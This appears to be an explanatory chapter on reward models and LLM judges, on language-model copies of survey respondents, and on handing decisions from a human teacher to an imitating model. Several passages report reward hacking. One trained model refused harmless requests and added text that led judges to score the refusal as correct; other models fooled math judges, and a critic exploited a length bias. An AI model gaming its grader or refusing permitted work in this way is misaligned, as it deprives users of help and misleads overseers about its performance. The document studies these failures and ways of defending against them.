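Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether it also makes the judge harder to exploit. They used a large reasoning model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks. Larger judges without reasoning delayed overoptimization and allowed a higher peak score, but every language model trained with them eventually scored poorly with the gold judge.

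Language models trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold judge. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of these models had stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests and added text that led judges to rate the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this trick. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against it did not help. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public test of creative writing, where this small model scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

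*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in creative writing. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered immediately trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the gold judge. An intermediate version of one reasoning judge also trained a better writer than the final version did, although it was less accurate (79.2% against 82.3%). Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the writer.

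The two studies may be consistent. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and their successful small judges had learned from its written reasoning. Reasoning judges that hadn't learned from it failed in the same way as judges without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered immediately, as did the small judges that trained the best writers. In both studies, the winning judges worked most like the gold judge, so they may have shared its preferences and errors. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result. When a different judge compared the best stories from two of their settings, it preferred those by writers trained without reasoning in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the writer trained without reasoning began with the same line.

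Agreement on fixed answers is therefore a poor predictor of what happens in training. Liu and colleagues gave one non-reasoning judge marking criteria written by the gold judge. Its agreement with the gold judge was then 0.897, where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.893 of their best reasoning judge. Language models still learned to exploit it in the same way they exploited other non-reasoning judges.

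### How well do model judges agree with people?

Most studies compare a judge's verdicts with those of human raters and use the raters' agreement with each other as a baseline. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A copy that approves every request agrees 97% of the time with a manager who approves 97% of them. The agreement expected by chance is also 97%, so the copy's kappa is 0.

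On tasks with clear criteria, model judges agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge looked for violations of written rules. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 between the people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), kappa between judges and people was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three questions, each within the range for pairs of human experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.80 between people and 0.78 to 0.82 for the judges it classes as human-like. This last similarity is partly due to the definition, because a judge had to score close to the human average to be classed as human-like.

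Judges agree much less with people when the criteria are vague. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's marks correlated with people's average marks at 0.58 for generated images, but at only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and judges rate the personality shown in samples of text. The two groups' ratings of single samples correlated at 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. The guardedness correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers averaged the ratings across each model's samples, so a judge may be good enough to compare models but not to grade one answer.

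Comparisons with an average opinion can flatter the judge. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated the political slant of 200 texts. The correlation between any two of them averaged 0.77, while the middle rating of three model judges had a correlation of 0.85 with the middle human rating. This looks better than human. But averaging removes individual noise, as it did for Goldberg's 29 clinicians. If ratings by another three people also had correlations of 0.77 with each other and with the first three, the two groups' averages would have a correlation of

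0.77 / ((1 + 2 × 0.77)/3) ≈ 0.91.

The three model judges were therefore good substitutes for people, though probably not quite as good as three more people. The same caution applies to *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where a judge matched the average of 16 experts better than the experts matched each other. Most marks there were also close to the maximum, so there was little variation to compare.

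Judges also have biases that such averages can hide. Kenton and colleagues found that their judge favoured long arguments. Many judges are sensitive to which answer comes first, so Raychev and colleagues ran theirs on each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. A small bias hardly affects agreement on ordinary answers, but a model in training can exploit it in every answer.

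### Asking people again

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the language model's current answers and retrain the reward model, much as DAgger collects new labels from situations the copy has reached. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of labelling divide the same total distance d equally, the final gold score rises by

βd log k.

Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so the first few rounds help most. This is predicted rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The pattern can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. New rounds also don't change the effect of ordinary noise, which α accounts for in the formula.

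Fresh labels help only if people can still recognise a bad answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more persuasive, so people accept wrong answers more often. Their fresh labels would then teach the reward model to make the same mistake.

### Using several graders

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes may not score highly with the others. Suppose three reward models give a strange answer scores of 9, 8 and 1, and an ordinary answer scores of 5, 5 and 6. The strange answer has the higher average, 6 against 5.3, but the ordinary answer has the higher minimum, 5 against 1, so ranking answers by their lowest score would favor the ordinary one.

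Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are extreme cases of

−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)],

where E averages over the reward models' scores r. When λ is very large, the result is the ordinary average, and when λ is close to zero it is the lowest score. With λ = 1, the strange answer gets 2.1 and the ordinary one 5.2, so a single low score counts heavily without deciding everything.

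*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging the scores of several reward models can bring the result closer to the true score and so reduce reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites two experimental studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that using groups of reward models reduces reward hacking. Eisenstein's team also found that some reward hacking remains.

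If several reward models all overrate the same bad answer, no way of combining their scores will help. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews these methods, says it is important that the reward signals be diverse. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that different judges still share a blind spot when they check a proposed answer without first working out their own, because a plausible answer is easier to find than to refute. It recommends making the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one it is grading.

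Kenton and colleagues instead added a second copy of the trained model as an opposing critic. It criticised each solution before the judge ruled, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. More importantly, it stayed near its peak instead of falling. The critic soon learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments, and the researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words.

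### Staying close to the starting model

The most common safeguard limits how far training can move the language model from its starting point, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the usual objective as the average of

r(x, y) − λ KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is usually the model before this stage of training. The larger λ is, the more reward the model must gain to justify moving away.

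Ackermann and colleagues measured the effect by training small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with a language model as judge. The models learned to fool the judge even though it was given the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Judge's reward, 0.5 billion parameters | Judge's reward, 1.5 billion parameters | Rule-based reward, 1.5 billion parameters |
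|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| Limit on distance | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The larger model failed almost completely without the limit on distance, but gave a useful result with it. The limit made almost no difference when a simple rule checked the answers, and some developers now leave it out in such cases. *Gradient regularization*, the researchers' own method, did better throughout. It lets the model move any distance but steers training away from solutions where a tiny change in the model would greatly change the reward, because a sudden peak in the reward often comes from a flaw in the grader.

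Other studies found less benefit from such a limit. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty helped no more than stopping early would have. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges without reasoning were exploited with or without the penalty. Of the limits Raychev and colleagues tried, the weakest produced the best stories according to the gold judge. But stopping early can replace a limit only if someone can tell when to stop, and a developer who has only the judge's scores can't, because those scores rise throughout training.

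The right distance also depends on how much the reward model has learned from people. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues prove that the true improvement can be at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality. Raising pM from 1,000 to 1 million raises the second limit from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. It also raises the largest useful K from about 7.6 nats to 14.5. Moving further than that gains nothing and leaves more room to exploit the reward model's errors. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best improvement grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although a large reward model supplied the comparisons instead of people.

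A limit on KL divergence is a weak defence against rare disasters, because it restricts the average change. Suppose the starting model gives a disastrous answer once in a million requests. Raising that to one in 100, while leaving everything else in proportion, produces a KL divergence of

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

Choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of about 0.19 nats. A limit that allows even this much improvement would also allow the disaster to become 10,000 times as common if the reward model scored it highly.

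## How closely do language models reproduce the people they stand in for?

The purchasing company could try to copy its manager without the log by interviewing them for two hours, giving a language model the transcript, and telling it to answer as the manager would. Researchers now build copies like this to stand in for survey respondents, subjects in psychology experiments, and people who try out software. Often they just put a description of the person in the prompt, without training the model on that person, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about people in general. Researchers can measure the likeness directly by asking the real person the same questions.

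### What a score of 85% means

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a language model to imitate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, on topics from their childhood to their views on policing. The researchers then gave the model the full transcript and had it answer, as that person, 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

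The copies chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. The people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The study's headline figure, *normalized accuracy*, is the first number divided by the second:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

The copies gave a different answer from the person on almost a third of the questions, not the 15% that the normalized score might suggest. Dividing by self-agreement is reasonable, because some of those mismatches come from people who don't answer consistently. But answers chosen at random would match 27% of the time, which gives a normalized score of 0.33. Copies given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or about 58% before the division. The two-hour interview therefore raised the match rate by about 11 percentage points.

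Scores can also go above 1, because a copy that always gives a person's usual answer can match that person's answers more often than the person repeats them. The purchasing manager's rush orders are an example.

The copies matched people less closely in economic games, in which players decide how to share or invest real money. The normalized correlation was 0.66, and copies given interviews made errors no smaller than copies given only demographic facts.

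The interviews may have given away survey answers. A 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, still matched people's answers 69.4% of the time. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

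### Telling one person from another

A copy of a specific person is often called a *digital twin*. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

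The table compares the twins with copies that had less information. Closeness is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the copy's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, closeness is 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
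| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A closeness of 75% is only two percentage points higher than the 73% reached by a model with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative, and at 0.2 it is weak.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They compared each person with their copy across many questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared many people with their copies. If everyone rates honesty 6 or 7 and cheating 1 or 2, a copy that always answers 6 and 1 would correlate strongly with each person across the two questions, even though its answers would be the same for everyone. Anyone who wants to predict which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people that Peng and colleagues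 used.

The two groups also disagree about whether detailed information makes a copy more like the person than like a generic model. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to a generic model's than to the real people's. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues found the same for copies based on demographic facts, which agreed with a generic copy 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. But copies based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the generic copy (64%).

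The newer model may account for some of this difference, but the questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes that a long interview or another part of the survey is likely to touch on, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material. The economic games point the same way. In the revision, even the best-informed copies predicted people's choices no better than if they had guessed the average choice every time. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data earlier.)

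It is also unclear how much better any copy could do with the information available. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on the same profiles plus up to 650 other people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no answers to the new questions, but they did as well as the program did with about 180 people's answers to each.

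### Too little variety

In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The effect is clear in opinion polls. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared members of a survey panel with their twins on nearly 300 questions. Each twin had a detailed demographic profile and 71 of the person's earlier survey answers, and took the survey one question at a time with its previous answers in view (Pew, *Methodology*, 2026).

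Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those of their "twins", language models that stand in for them. The twins' results were off by 12 percentage points on average. Nearly half of the questions had an answer that no twin chose. For example, 11% of the people thought abortion should be illegal in all cases, but none of the twins did. On trade between China and the United States, 98% of the twins thought China benefits more, compared with 42% of the people.

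Some loss of variety follows from trying to predict each person well. In Pew's surveys, 58% of Republicans and people leaning Republican had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 95% of their twins. Suppose nothing in the profiles shows which of them hold the minority view. The best guess for each person is then "favourable", which is right 58% of the time. Twins that reproduced the real split at random would be right only

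0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 51%

of the time. Making the best guess about every individual therefore turns a modest majority into near unanimity, much as a low temperature makes a chess model always play its teachers' most common move. Adding randomness would restore the split without showing who holds which view. Only better information about the people can improve both.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the distortion depends on the model. Pew found that, on a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it was, while Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate.

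Simulated people's attitudes also follow their political ideology more closely than real people's do. In Park and colleagues' revision, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for copies based on demographic facts, and 0.38 for copies that also had interviews and survey answers. The added information raised the spread of answers from 70% of the human level to 87%.

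Copies matched people less closely when they knew too much or reasoned too well. This is the reverse of an information gap in which the person knows more than the copy. Only 52% of Pew's respondents could identify a right guaranteed by the First Amendment, but 98% of their copies could. The respondents were also about four times as likely as the copies to answer "not sure".

### Centaur: predicting choices without following the task?

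Another way to build a stand-in is to train it on human behaviour in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned the open language model Llama on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

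Psychologists usually write a separate mathematical model for each kind of task. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted people's responses better than these models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It could also predict the responses of participants it had not trained on, and it still worked when Binz and colleagues gave a familiar task a new cover story, changed its structure, or moved to a subject not in the training data.

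Critics doubt that Centaur makes these predictions by following the task as a person would. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes tests that removed the instructions, removed all the context, or gave misleading instructions. A person could not do the tasks properly under these conditions, but Centaur often still predicted the recorded choices better than the specialised models did, and better than the original Llama did with the correct instructions.

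*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* traces much of Centaur's advantage to the participant's earlier choices. If someone has pressed the left button three times and tends to repeat themselves, a model can predict the next press without information about what the buttons do. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the researchers gave it no information about the task, but it did worse than those models on some tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

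When Centaur simulates a whole participant, the earlier choices it relies on are its own, so a bad start could mislead it. The driving copy that relied on the driver's last action had a similar weakness.

A researcher quoted by Live Science pointed out that the tests with altered instructions covered only four tasks, and that Centaur still did best with the context intact. The researcher nevertheless thought the tests had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's success on new tasks is still evidence that it learned more than the habits of particular participants, but accurate predictions alone don't show that it makes choices the way people do.

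Some uses don't require this. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model suggested that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

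The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can read and test it. The researchers used Centaur to show which choices were predictable, so it did not matter how it predicted them.

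Peng and colleagues also built twins of individuals using Centaur, a model trained on many people's choices, but these did worse than the twins based on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the unfamiliar format of the questions may explain the result.

### Simulated users

Developers test AI agents on customers played by language models. One popular test, τ-bench, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. The agent has to talk to the simulated customer, look up records and follow the company's rules. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, the agent passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its replies include all the information the task requires.

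*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on these 165 tasks, using the same agent for both. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, asked for clarification differently, and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

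Each turn in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference at the start can affect everything that follows. Suppose a real customer writes only "my flight is wrong", while a simulated one gives the booking number, the date and the desired change. An agent that never asks for missing details can pass a test with the simulated customer and fail with the real one. If developers also train the agent with simulated customers, it gets little practice at asking and could learn mistakes that a real customer would have objected to.

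Simulated users often rated the agent more favourably than people did. τ-bench's pass-or-fail score doesn't make up for this, because an agent can frustrate a customer and still pass by leaving the database in the right state.

Simulated users are still useful for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. If they overrate every agent by the same amount, the ranking stays correct, but it becomes less reliable when one agent depends more than another on a cooperative customer.

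### Which uses can tolerate the differences

Averaging the answers of more twins does not remove the errors they share, even though estimating averages seems the safest use for them. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations (σ) on average, a squared error of about 0.12σ². The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so a random sample of about eight people would be as accurate (Peng and colleagues round this to ten).

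Copies are better at predicting which of several options will work best. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. A charity with 20 draft appeals could reasonably use such a model to choose five for a real trial.

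Researchers should not use a model's copies of people to decide how many participants a trial needs. In Park and colleagues' revision, even the best-informed copies overestimated the size of experimental effects by a factor of 4.9 (the median across five experiments). The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a trial planned from these copies could be about 24 times too small.

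Another option is to combine the copies with real answers. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, analyse several ways to do this. In a simple version, researchers survey a random sample of people, make twins of everyone in a much larger group, and estimate the group's average as

(average of the real answers) + λ × (average of all twins − average of the sampled people's twins),

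where λ is a weight. If every twin's answer is nine points too high, the error cancels out in the second bracket. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of about 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people and their twins. If r is 0.2, as in Peng and colleagues' studies, 1,000 real answers become worth about 1,040. If r were 0.7, they would be worth nearly 2,000.

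Decisions about individuals need a much closer likeness. Suppose answers follow a bell curve and r is 0.2. To predict which of two people would give the higher answer, comparing their twins' answers gives the right result about 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. A lender or employer would therefore learn little about an applicant from the applicant's twin.

Minority opinions can disappear from the results, and the copies also tend to represent some groups less accurately than others. The average error in Pew's study was 15.1 points for Black adults and 12.5 for White adults. Among Hispanic adults, 97% of the twins said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 43% of the adults themselves. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Better information can reduce such differences.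 In Park and colleagues' revision, it narrowed the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered.

Copies are also unreliable when events change people's minds. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins put it at 46% both times. Most of the error came from Republicans, whose real support had declined. Even on more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before, the average error was again 12 points.

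Testing copies on famous experiments can hide this weakness. People tend to stick with whichever option someone has already selected for them, which is called the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same effect.

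## When is it safe for the teacher to leave?

Suppose the purchasing copy does well in every test and the manager moves to another job. From then on, nobody corrects the copy's mistakes or adds new decisions to the log. Prices, suppliers and company policy keep changing. The manager's decisions would have changed with them, but the copy keeps applying what it learned from the old decisions.

Other people also adapt to the copy. A supplier might find that the copy blocks most invoices above $5,000 and approves most smaller ones, and start splitting large bills in two. A manager who saw three half-sized bills in a week would probably phone the supplier.

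The manager changes too. In his Arbital post on the counterfactual loop, Christiano notes that someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do. He thinks this is easy to prevent if one person reviews a few decisions a day from thousands of machines. But the purchasing company has only one copy. If the copy starts to fail after three years, the company will have to call back a manager who hasn't approved an order in that time.

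### Why a supervised record misleads

The company could first run a trial in which the copy decides and the manager may overrule it. A good result would show that the two work well together, but it would be much weaker evidence that the copy works well alone, because the company would not see what would have happened if the manager had not stepped in.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, had this problem with its *safety drivers*, people who sit at the wheel of a self-driving car and take over when necessary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area, only 65,000 of them with nobody at the wheel.

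For each takeover, the researchers simulated what the car would have done without it. They gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover and let it drive on for a few seconds. If the car's simulated path crossed the recorded path of another road user, they used a model of human reactions to check whether that person would have had time to brake or swerve.

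Of the 47 contacts counted, 29 were simulated, including five of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag. In four of the simulated collisions, a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing down to turn right. The safety driver took over each time, so an ordinary crash record would not include them.

Counting every takeover as a failure would also be misleading, because more than 99.9% of them would have ended without contact. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. The model gives one reaction where real people would vary, and each simulation covers only a few seconds. That may be enough for a near miss on the road, but the effects of a purchasing mistake can take months to appear.

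### How much evidence a low failure rate needs

If the copy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. We would need about 3 million trials without a failure to be equally confident that it is below one in a million.

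Suppose the worst thing the purchasing copy can do is sign a contract that loses $2 million, and the company will accept an average loss of $10,000 a quarter from this risk. The chance of signing such a contract must then be at most 0.5% a quarter. Showing this by experience alone would take 3/0.005 = 600 quarters without a failure, or 150 years. A single good year rules out only a chance above 53% a quarter. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.)

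The company could get more evidence by testing the copy on invented contracts. If about one dangerous contract arrives each quarter, 600 invented ones would provide as many trials as 150 years of business, and the copy could rule on them in an afternoon. But the results would apply to real contracts only as far as the invented ones resemble them, and a swindler has good reason to write a contract that differs from those tested.

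The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose the copy wrongly approves 1% of orders priced in a foreign currency, and only one order in 10,000 is priced that way. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, so it will probably get through 48,000 orders without a failure. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of one in 16,000. If the company opens an office abroad and a tenth of its orders are now in foreign currencies, the same copy's failure rate rises to one in 1,000, which is 16 times the bound.

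The rule also requires failures to be independent. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Cars with similar software are likely to make the same mistake in the same construction zone, so three such cars provide less evidence than three independent trials.

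### A copy that asks when its models disagree

The teacher can leave gradually instead of on a fixed date, by answering fewer and fewer questions. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed a copy that asks its teacher fewer and fewer questions, and proved that it stays close to its teacher.

Earlier theory assumes that the task restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues consider a single run with no restarts. For example, a sales representative who offends a client cannot start the relationship over, and no simulator could anticipate everything that clients might want.

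The method works like this:

1. The copy starts with a list of possible models of the teacher. Each has a weight, which is the probability that it is the true one.
2. Whenever the teacher makes a decision, the copy multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that decision. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the engineers choose.
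4. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the copy asks the teacher to decide.

Suppose the purchasing copy has two models of how the manager handles double-price rush orders.

| | Approve | Block | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
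| Lenient model | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Copy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The copy therefore asks the manager about one rush order in five. Suppose the strict model is the true one. Each time the manager blocks an order, the odds in favour of the strict model triple, because a block is three times as likely under that model as under the lenient one. Each time the manager approves one, the odds fall to 7/9 of their previous value. If the two models start with equal weights and α is 0.01, the copy drops the lenient model once the strict one is 99 times as likely. This takes about 30 answers on average, or 150 rush orders. After that, the copy approves 70% of rush orders, as the manager does, and stops asking about them.

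The copy always asks when the models disagree completely. Suppose one model assigns probability one to paying into a bank account that changed that week, and the other assigns it zero. The lowest probability is then zero for both paying and not paying, so the copy asks the manager. The manager's first answer rules out one of the models.

#### What the theorems guarantee

As long as the true model is among those the copy keeps, the copy never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the teacher would. But when the copy asks, the teacher might choose the same action, which adds to its total probability. If the copy asks with probability θ, the total is at most (1 + θ) times the teacher's probability. In the example, the copy asks with probability 0.2 and the teacher approves rush orders with probability 0.7, so the total probability of approval is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, or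 1.2 times the teacher's.

Over a long run these factors multiply, so the copy stays close to the teacher only if it asks less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the true model's starting weight. The sum runs over all future steps. Because it is finite, the probability of asking must approach zero, although the copy may never stop asking altogether.

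The chance that the copy ever drops the true model is at most α/w, or 2% in the example. If the copy keeps the true model, events that would be extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge remain unlikely with the copy, and events the teacher would never cause do not happen.

This kind of guarantee is meant for disasters. Bounds on the average loss assume a limit to how bad one run can be, and under them a rise in the probability of a disaster from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second rise is far more worrying, because people usually keep devastating events very rare.

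The numerical bounds are extremely weak. In the two-model example, the right-hand side of the formula is 120 million. That would allow the copy to keep asking about one rush order in five for 15 billion orders, when it should need to do so for only about 150. The bound on unlikely events is even looser. For 6,000 decisions, it is informative only if the event's probability under the teacher is below about one in 10 to the power of 70,000. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether better rates are possible. They have shown, though, that a copy can safely take over a task that never restarts, given the right list of models.

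#### Fussy clients

The method was tested on an invented travel agency. The teacher chooses restaurants for three clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the teacher says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits if the evidence favors some other pattern of choices by more than 100 to 1. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single restaurant without a star.

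In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the copy averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. A client wants a restaurant in only three-eighths of the steps, so the questions covered 1.5% of all steps but roughly 4% of the real decisions, and the copy made the rest itself.

#### What the method assumes

In this test, the copy's list of models included the true teacher, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues admit that this requirement is often unrealistic. If the purchasing manager approves 80% of rush orders, both models in the example are wrong, but the copy will still settle on one of them and stop querying the manager.

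The engineers also have to set α well below the true model's starting weight, which they can only guess. Computing is another obstacle, because the copy has to update the weight of every model on its list and check all the plausible ones before each decision. In the travel agency, the calculation stayed small because the three clients and their four features could be handled separately. No similar shortcut is available for a large neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. A practical version would have to use a few trained networks as its list, as EnsembleDAgger does, and the theorems would no longer apply.

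The strongest results also assume that the teacher and the surroundings respond the same way no matter who made the earlier decisions. This assumption fails if suppliers start splitting their bills because a machine now checks them, or if a manager gets out of practice because he or she is rarely consulted.

### Spot checks and requests for help

A simpler arrangement is to send the teacher a fixed share of decisions, chosen at random. Another is to send only the decisions the copy is unsure about, as several of the interactive training methods do. The table compares both with Cohen and colleagues' method.

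| | When the teacher decides | Mistakes the copy is confident about | Teacher's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot checks | On a fixed share of cases | Turn up as often as chance allows | Constant |
| Handing over when unsure | When doubt exceeds a limit | Do not turn up | Uneven, with sudden peaks |
| Cohen and colleagues' method | More often when plausible models disagree | Turn up only if a plausible model disagrees | Fades, but rises in unfamiliar situations |

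Spot checks are poor at finding rare mistakes. If the purchasing manager reviews 1% of a quarter's 6,000 requests, they check 60 decisions. Even if all 60 are right, the 3/n rule allows an error rate of up to 5%, or 300 wrong decisions a quarter. If the copy pays six forged invoices in a quarter, the manager has only a 6% chance of reviewing any of them, and a review after payment doesn't recover the money.

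Still, spot checks are the only one of the three that doesn't depend on the copy being uncertain. Suppose the manager decides to stop buying from a certain country. If all the copy's models approve such orders, the copy won't consult the manager and will keep approving them. A random check will eventually include one of these orders.

The company can combine the methods. It might send the manager every request the copy is unsure about, every contract above $100,000 and a random 1% of everything else. The random sample would measure how often the copy is wrong when it is confident.

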